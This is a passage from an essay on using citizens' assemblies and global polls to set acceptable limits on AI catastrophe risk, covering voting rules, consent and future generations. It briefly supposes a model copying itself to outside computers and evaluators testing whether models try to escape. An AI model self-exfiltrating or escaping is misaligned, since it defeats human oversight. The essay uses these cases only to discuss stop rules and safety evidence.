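Legislators already know that voters are uneasy about AI. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Opponents of the rules can answer that these people have not thought about China. A deliberative poll could test this by surveying Republicans before and after they heard the best case for racing. If most still wanted the rules, the 11 senators would find it harder to dismiss their opinion as uninformed.

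The views of people abroad might backfire with an administration that opposes "globalist regulation", so organisers should publish each large country's results separately. In China, no opposition party could campaign on the results, but officials might still pay attention to public opinion there.

An assembly also lacks the staying power of a political movement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation and should study enduring publics instead. A hundred people who go home after three months can't threaten a senator with defeat the way a trade union or church can by campaigning until the next election. If a global assembly involved millions of people, as Patel and Wilson hope, local groups might outlast it. Otherwise, an existing movement would have to take up its recommendations.

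### Promises made in advance

A company could promise to comply before it knows the verdict. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises OpenAI-backed proposals for public input because they would be binding only if the company later decided so. The post describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which suggests that companies will not give up much unless somebody makes them. Some companies have moved their own safety thresholds, which is a good reason to expect that they would also change the terms of a vague promise.

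A useful promise would state what the company will do for each possible result. It might read, "If most people would wait a year to lower the risk by half a percentage point, we will delay each new model for as long as independent evaluators expect at least that much improvement." The company could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) presents a framework for evaluating attempts to make AI more democratic. Outsiders could use such a framework to distinguish a company that has handed over a decision from one that has only asked for advice.

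Companies could also word the promise so that it takes effect only once all the main rivals have made it. In the stag hunt, this protects a company from slowing down alone, as long as the others keep their word and inspectors can tell if they don't. American competition law may forbid companies to agree on such limits, so they would probably need the government's permission.

### Government contracts

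As customers, governments can influence AI companies. California has given its employees an AI assistant called Poppy, and North Dakota's Legislative Council uses AI to summarise bills. Frazier and Reddie (2026), who report both examples in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, want the public to have a say in the values of the models governments buy.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using federal purchasing to give a citizens' panel influence over AI companies. A lottery would choose 100 Americans for a "People's AI Constitution Council". After three months of training, they would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations, universities and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. A federal agency, the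 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each constitution behave. Only companies that adopted one of the three selected constitutions could sell models to the federal government.

No company would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts, and he thinks private customers would come to prefer the same models. The council would therefore have leverage over companies that most citizens' assemblies lack. Congress or the president would still have to create it, although a state such as California could try the idea with its own purchases.

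Frazier's council would decide how models behave, not how fast companies build them. A government could add a rule on pace, for example by buying only from companies that wait 60 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The rule would have to cover everything the company does, because otherwise the company could sell the government a slowly developed model while quickly developing another for internal use. The council would also consist only of Americans, so people in other countries would have no say.

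### The record in France and Ireland

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened the French Citizens' Convention for Climate and promised to act on its proposals "without filter", by sending them to parliament, putting them to a referendum or turning them directly into regulations. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met for seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them almost immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways.

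Estimates differ on how many of the rest succeeded. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by sortition, claims that more than 60 per cent have become policy, which would be at least 90 proposals. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about one in ten as adopted unchanged. At their last meeting that year, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

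Much of the difference comes from proposals that the government weakened. The members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban ended only three routes. A minister and a member can therefore disagree about whether the proposal was adopted or rejected. The same disagreement would arise if an assembly on AI recommended a one-year delay and a government imposed a 60-day one, so the assembly should state the minimum that would count as compliance.

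Ireland's assemblies had more visible results. The country's constitution can be changed only by referendum, so the government already had a procedure for acting on recommendations it accepted. A convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair supported same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended much freer access to abortion in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters repealed the constitutional ban the following year.

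Other Irish recommendations failed. The same convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held a referendum on it. Nor does an assembly's support guarantee the public's. In 2024 voters rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality, with 68 and 74 per cent voting against, after the government had altered some of the wording.

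In both Ireland and France, the government had asked for advice and had the power to act on it, though the French government still weakened much of what it received. The governments that would have to act on AI have not asked for advice, and one of them opposes the idea of a slowdown. The Irish successes are therefore better evidence for a national assembly on AI that a willing government calls than for a global one that civil society sets up on its own.

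### Objections to the authority of a random sample

A randomly chosen member of a citizens' assembly, such as a teacher from Kerala, may resemble millions of people in age, sex and education, but those people did not elect her and cannot remove her. Jurors are also unelected, and people accept them because the law gives them their task. Governments could give an assembly a similar legal role, and Landemore asks them for official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. Until they do, the assembly can only advise. Its supporters can fairly say that the executives who now set the pace of AI development have no permission from the public either, which is a reason to listen to the assembly but not to obey it.

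The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper problem in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose 60 per cent of both humanity and a random sample would wait for safer AI, but only 45 per cent of the sample would still wait after deliberating. The sample's views no longer match those of the rest of humanity, because its members have heard arguments that others have not. If governments follow the sample, they ask for what Lafont calls blind deference, because people who still want to wait are expected to accept the judgement of strangers who are not accountable to them, for reasons that have not persuaded them.

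Even if the woman had attended the assembly, she would probably have kept her opinion, because in this example only a quarter of those who wanted to wait changed their minds, assuming nobody moved in the other direction. The sample's result gives her no reason to think she is wrong, but the argument that convinced the others could persuade her. Lafont would use assemblies to stimulate public debate, not to replace it, and Ireland came close to this, because voters could consider the assembly's reasons before they decided for themselves. If AI advances too quickly for such a debate, people will have to defer to somebody, and if an assembly publishes its reasons, they can at least dispute them.

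Organisers or outside interests could also capture an assembly. In the podcast episode *Citizens' Assemblies* (Stefanotti), Claudia Chwalisz of DemNext, which promotes democratic innovation, points out that members chosen by lottery do not have to seek re-election or pay for a campaign. This makes them less dependent on donors than politicians are, but it does not protect them from organisers who choose the experts or companies that learn their names once they start work. The more binding the verdict, the more it would be worth paying to influence. An assembly with real power would therefore need secret ballots, a ban on gifts and an independent body to select the experts.

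AI tools make this supervision harder. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. An official who can't tell whether an AI-written summary is fair has to trust the company that supplied the model, which might be one the assembly wants to slow down. For an assembly of 100 people, the simplest solution is to have human note-takers write the summaries.

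Finally, assemblies might displace elected bodies. In her book *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore argues that people chosen by lottery should govern instead of elected politicians. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* replies that this would disempower ordinary citizens as surely as it would politicians. If a world assembly replaced elected bodies and had 1,000 new members every year, people would lose their vote, and only about one in 140,000 of those now alive would serve in the next 60 years.

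An advisory assembly on AI could weaken elected bodies, even though it would take away nobody's vote and no elected body now represents the whole world on the subject. A company that had paid for an assembly could tell legislators that the public had already given its view and that no law was necessary. To prevent this, organisers could send the recommendations to parliaments as well as to companies, and ask each parliament to debate and vote on them in public.

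## Which questions such an exercise could settle

A global poll or citizens' assembly could show how much risk people would accept for a stated benefit, but not how large the risk is or whether China would keep an agreement. The essay on what an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide similarly proposes that assemblies state what society values and how much risk it will bear, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would act in emergencies within limits an assembly had set beforehand.

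### Five questions about one model

Suppose a company wants to train a model that could do most AI research without human help. A global poll could ask how much risk of catastrophe would be worth taking for the cures the model might bring. An engineer may know more than a farmer about the size of the risk, but she has no more right to decide how much of it he should bear.

Physicists have sometimes decided for everybody how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With today's population, that risk equals about 25,000 expected deaths. The physicist Kent (2003) tells this story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*,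 along with a more recent one about physicists who called a particle collider safe because they put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below one in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The physicists were qualified to calculate the limit, but not to decide for everyone else that it was low enough. Kent wants people to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and a poll or assembly could help them do so.

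Asking more people does not help much in estimating the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. A crowd can guess the weight of an ox quite well, because everyone can see the ox and their errors mostly cancel out. People's guesses about a catastrophe come from the same few experts, films and headlines, so a million guesses could share the same error. The Harvard audience surveyed by Kestin and Soares gave an estimate about ten times the median among AI researchers, and a vote could not show which group was closer to the truth.

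*Would rivals slow down too?* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes the race would happen without him. Inspectors could judge whether he is right better than a random sample of people could. But people in the sample could say whether they would want their own country to slow down if there were a 30 per cent chance that its rival would cheat.

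*Should the company stop the training run tonight?* If its monitors found the model copying itself to outside computers, an assembly couldn't meet in time, and publishing the details might help someone steal the model. But an assembly that met a year earlier could have decided when officials must stop a run, for how long and who may restart it. Its members would have to weigh false alarms against missed ones. In the earlier illustration, where a successful launch ends natural death, a stop that postpones superintelligence by a week leads to up to 1.2 million more deaths. If a genuine alarm means a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and stopping the run removes that risk, then stopping at every alarm saves lives on average as long as at least one alarm in 70 is genuine.

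*Did the company keep its promise?* If it promised to wait 60 days before using the model to develop the next one, and its records show that it waited 52, inspectors can establish that it did not. If the company replies that it needed the model to repair a dangerous fault, an assembly is well placed to judge whether that excuse is good enough, but only if the promise was clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 10 per cent on how well it describes the risks it will tolerate. The company's framework mentions "severe harm" without defining it and aims for an "acceptable" level of risk, so reviewers would find it hard to prove that the company had broken its word. The evaluation recommends that companies state a maximum probability and severity, for example in deaths or economic damage.

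### Facts that depend on values

P depends on values as well as facts, because somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition that includes the permanent loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and people disagree about which futures are desirable. Suppose two experts both see a 3 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone and a 10 per cent chance that it will run the world permanently, keeping people healthy and comfortable but powerless. One expert considers the second outcome a catastrophe and puts P at 13 per cent, while the other would like to live in such a world and puts P at 3 per cent, even though they agree on every prediction.

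Definitions of smaller disasters also depend on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set the threshold for catastrophic financial harm at 100 billion dollars because that fitted the experts' intuitions better than a lower figure. That is about a third of one per cent of the United States' annual output, but several times Malawi's. What counts as a benefit is also a matter of judgement, since not everyone in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superhuman AI to end ageing and death.

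How much evidence people need before they call something safe also depends on what they could lose. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. But if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse and start talking about probabilities. If evaluators test a model 1,000 times and it never tries to escape, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. That may be good enough for a model that suggests recipes but not for one that runs a laboratory, so evaluators can't decide from statistics alone when to stop testing.

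The essay's division of labour therefore needs correcting. Experts should estimate the probability of each outcome separately, rather than give one combined figure for "catastrophe". The assembly should decide which outcomes count, how bad each one is and how strong the evidence of safety has to be. Some questions would still be purely factual, such as whether the model copied itself to another computer.

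### How to combine people's answers

Suppose an assembly of 100 people has agreed on what counts as a catastrophe. Each member writes down the highest P they would accept in return for an end to most deaths from disease. Forty people write 0.1 per cent, 35 write 2 per cent and 25 write 20 per cent. These answers are about values and as clear as anyone could wish, but they still don't amount to a decision, because the limit depends on how the organisers combine them:

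| Rule | Limit on P | Members who accept that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must accept it | 0.1% | 100 |
| At least two-thirds must accept it | 0.1% | 100 |
| At least half must accept it (the median) | 2% | 60 |
| Average of all the answers (the mean) | 5.74% | 25 |

If experts put P at 1 per cent, the assembly approves the launch under the median rule and rejects it under the two-thirds rule. If they put P at 4 per cent, the assembly approves the launch only under the mean rule, even though three-quarters of the members object.

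The mean is the worst of these rules for this purpose. The 25 boldest members account for 5 of its 5.74 percentage points. If they exaggerated by writing 80 per cent instead of 20, the mean would rise to almost 21 per cent, while the median would stay at 2. The median also has a simple democratic meaning, since a majority would accept a launch at that risk and a majority would reject one at any higher risk.

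A two-thirds rule protects more of the people who object, but it favours whatever happens when the vote fails. The risk limit is 0.1 per cent if two-thirds must agree to a launch, but 2 per cent if two-thirds must agree to stop one, because only 40 members object to a risk just below 2 per cent. Organisers should therefore settle the rule, and what happens without a decision, before they see any answers. They should also publish the full distribution of answers so that people who prefer another rule can apply it.

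Counting countries instead of people can change the result much more. Suppose the 40 most cautious members all come from one large country, the 35 in the middle from two medium-sized ones and the 25 boldest from seven small ones. If each country has one vote, seven of the ten, more than two-thirds, accept a risk of 20 per cent. The two-thirds rule then gives a limit 200 times as high as when each person had one vote.

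The argument for counting countries is that governments sign treaties, and small countries may not join if India and China can always outvote them. But if each country had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu would have more than 100,000 times as much influence as a citizen of India. A better compromise is to require a majority of both people and countries, as Switzerland does with voters and cantons when it changes its constitution. In the example, this gives a limit of 2 per cent. But for a question about values, the figure that counts people equally should come first, because the risk is to people.

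### When groups disagree

A single limit may hide a conflict between old and young, or between rich and poor. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides. An AI executive does all three. A Californian with cancer and a farmer in Malawi would both be exposed to the risk of a launch, and neither of them decides. But the Californian might be among the first to benefit, while the farmer might wait decades for the medicines. An assembly gives some people like them a part in the decision, but it doesn't change who benefits.

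When people disagree about a launch, it would often be better to change the offer than to average their answers. If people in poor countries reject a launch mainly because the treatments would reach them late, companies and governments could promise to supply every country at the same time, and organisers could ask again. If the disagreement then disappears, it was about fairness rather than how much risk to take. If it remains, governments at least know that money won't resolve it.

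The same approach may help when age groups disagree. Suppose most people over 70 would launch at a P of 2 per cent and most people under 30 would wait. Governments could spend more on medical research that doesn't need superintelligence and let seriously ill people try experimental drugs sooner, so that old people would lose less from a delay.

Giving one age group more votes is harder to defend. A 20-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about 60 more years and a 75-year-old about 12, so weighting votes by the years at stake would give the younger person five times as many. But the older person could reply that a ten-year delay might deprive them of nearly everything they hope to gain from a launch, while the younger one would only have to wait. Each has a reasonable claim to extra weight, and counting their votes equally avoids choosing between those claims.

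### Whether a majority may impose the risk

If the assembly's median became the rule, a company could launch at a P of 2 per cent. The 40 members who wrote 0.1 per cent would then face 20 times the highest risk they would accept. If the world's opinions were split the same way, those members would represent about 3.3 billion people.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump over an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but suppose two of the three say yes. Few people would think their votes entitle the driver to jump with the third passenger still in the car. He could at least let her out first, whereas nobody can escape a hostile superintelligence.

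Doctors deal with this problem through informed consent, since a patient can refuse an operation. If a technology that affects everybody required the same consent, one person in 8.3 billion could stop it, so Häggström does not ask for everyone's agreement. But calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading if people have no veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* points out that requiring everyone's agreement would also create "a society of stalemates" in ordinary life, because any resident could stop anyone else from driving through town.

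The encyclopedia's solution is to give everyone a right not to be exposed to risk by others, with an exception when the risk is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. A driver endangers her neighbours, but they may endanger her in the same way, and all of them can get to work. The farmer in Malawi can't expose an AI company's shareholders to a comparable danger in return, so the exception would apply to him only if he received a fair share of the benefits. Even then, he might honestly consider a 2 per cent risk of death too high.

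Supporters of speed can reply that delay imposes deaths too. If 40 of the assembly's 100 members could block a launch, the other 60 would have to wait without having agreed to the delay. The veto would protect people from the dangers of the launch but leave them exposed to the dangers of waiting.

Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation suggests why a launch may still need consent more than a delay does. A dying patient may accept a treatment that has a 2 per cent chance of killing him, but he isn't entitled to demand one that has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone in the hospital, including the visitors. If they were all dying too, they might reasonably agree to it, but many are healthy and could wait for something safer. His illness gives him a strong claim to their help, though not obviously a right to risk their lives.

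Common intuitions about fairness can support either launching or waiting. The encyclopedia compares exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1 per cent chance each. The first option has slightly fewer expected deaths, but many people would choose the second because it doesn't place nearly the whole burden on one person. A patient who will almost certainly die during a delay could use this argument for launching. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, people may prefer a one in 1,000 chance of a single death to a one in 100,000 chance of 50 deaths. The first has twice as many expected deaths but avoids a large disaster, so someone who wants to wait could use this argument. Organisers should put both arguments to the participants, because a considered judgement about P has to take both into account.

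Many supporters of democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is a good reason to ask the world, because a launch and a delay both affect everyone. But having a say does not mean having a veto, and a poll of 10,000 people gives a direct say only to those people. The poll would be evidence of what humanity might agree to, rather than humanity's agreement. A company that won 60 per cent support could not truthfully claim that the other 40 per cent had consented. Häggström wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

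A majority against a launch at the current level of risk would carry more weight than a majority for it, because a company with majority support would still have to justify the launch to everyone else. The required majority should therefore increase with the risk, perhaps from a simple majority at 0.1 per cent to a much larger one at 2 per cent. An assembly could discuss where to set these thresholds, which is also a question about values.

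### People who cannot be asked

Nearly three in ten people are under 18, and most polls leave them out, although they are best able to wait for AI. Organisers could survey teenagers with their parents' permission, but they would need someone to speak for younger children. One idea, Demeny voting, gives parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that laboratory experiments have not shown that this method makes decisions more favourable to future generations. Parents may cast the extra votes the same way as their own.

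People who have not been born can't answer, and it isn't obvious how much their interests should count. Kent suggests asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who says yes probably places a high value on future lives. Kent roughly estimates that the destruction of the Earth would prevent 100 million billion future lives, about ten million times the number of people now alive. If the benefits went only to the living, counting future lives as much as present ones would reduce an acceptable risk of 2 per cent to one in 500 million. Kent finds the question difficult and thinks policy should follow the majority's view, which a poll could measure.

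Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, has tried to give future people a voice through a method he calls Future Design. In the experiments, groups of three chose between two sums of money. If they took the larger one, the next group would have less to choose from. If they took the smaller one, the next group would have the same choice as they had. Researchers then tried several ways of making people consider those who came after them:

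| Method | Chose the smaller sum without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three speaks for future generations (first experiment) | 28% | 60% |
| The same method in Dhaka, Bangladesh | about 30% | about 30% |
| All three first choose as the next generation would want, then choose again as themselves (Dhaka) | about 30% | over 80% |
| The reasons for the choice are published and kept for later generations (Nepal) | 64% | 85% |

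In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba used the approach to plan for 2060. Some residents discussed the future as themselves, while others put on festival coats and imagined they were living in 2060. Those speaking as themselves mostly projected present problems forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes. Those imagining life in 2060 were more inventive and wanted to turn a local mountain into a nature park named after a writer who had climbed it. In a later session on the water supply, the same citizens proposed raising their own water rates, and the town did so.

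Imagining the future can also change how people treat one another. In one experiment, people of higher social status gave themselves more income than others, but divided it almost equally when they took the part of future people. An assembly in which rich and poor countries disagree might therefore try the exercise before it votes. Saijo also has the impression, which he does not present as a research result, that older people, who usually defend their present interests, often become more far-sighted than the young when they play this role.

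Saijo invented the method, so independent tests would be valuable. The money experiments are also easier than a decision about AI, because everyone knew which choice was better for the next group. In a debate about AI, a member who speaks for the people of 2100 could argue for delay, since those people can't exist if humanity dies out. She could also argue for speed if she thought superintelligence would prevent a nuclear war. Her role would make the other members think further ahead, but they still wouldn't know what future people want.

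Members who represent future generations should therefore speak but not have extra votes. If the organisers added 21 such members to the assembly of 100, and all of them wrote 0.1 per cent, the median would fall from 2 to 0.1 per cent. With 19 it would stay at 2. No principle determines how many seats future generations should have, so the organisers would in effect be choosing the result. It would be better to have every member take the side of future generations for an afternoon and then vote as themselves, as in Dhaka. Saijo reports that separate groups for the present and the future often end in deadlock, while people who have tried both views find it easier to reconcile them. Publishing the reasons for each decision is even cheaper, and it worked well in Nepal.

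Some researchers would prefer a permanent institution, such as a Ministry of the Future with departments in local government, according to VoxEU. A ministry could represent future people's interests between assemblies, but it would belong to one government, and its staff might interpret those interests to suit their minister.

Animals can't be asked either, nor can AI systems, which might one day have interests of their own. An assembly could discuss how much they should count, but only humans would decide the answer.

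### How long an answer stays valid

A limit on P stays useful longer than a decision about a particular launch. If the limit is 2 per cent and evaluators raise their estimate of P for a new model from 1.5 to 3 per cent, the answer changes from launch to wait without another poll. But the limit can also go out of date, for example if ordinary medicine improves and people have less to gain from superintelligence.

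The limit would also be dangerous if companies applied it to each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström points out that a company might accept this risk for one model, then for its successor, while its rivals did the same. If every launch carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the total risk of extinction after 35 launches would be just over 50 per cent.

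The question should therefore ask about the total risk from a set of launches, such as all frontier models launched in the next ten years. If the limit were 2 per cent for five launches, each could carry a risk of about 0.4 per cent. If the first used 1.2 percentage points, about 0.8 would remain for the other four. Some people will want to restore the full 2 per cent after each safe launch, because the danger from that launch has passed, but doing so every time would again let the total grow without limit. Organisers should ask respondents whether they would restore it, since people who give the same number may disagree about this.

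Every answer should also have an expiry date, perhaps two years after the vote, and a list of events that would end it sooner. These could include a major accident, a medical breakthrough or a large change in who would receive the benefits. A new estimate of P need not be listed if the limit already accounts for it. After the expiry date, the old limit could remain in force for a few months while people decide on a new one, so that companies would gain nothing by waiting for it to lapse.

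A standing panel could make this easier. For example, 1,000 people could serve for two years, with half replaced every year, and answer the same questions every three months without needing a full briefing each time. Following the same people also measures change more precisely. Two separate random samples of 1,000 can differ by more than four percentage points by chance alone. If people's answers are fairly stable, a panel's results might differ by chance by only about two points. The panel could also meet within a week of an accident and review what officials had done.

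Panel members would become less like the people they represent. After a year of briefings they would know far more about AI than their neighbours, and lobbyists would have had time to identify them. Organisers should therefore also put the main question to a fresh random sample every year. If the panel accepted a risk of 2 per cent and the new sample only 0.5 per cent, the organisers would have to find out whether the panel had learned something important or had grown used to the danger.
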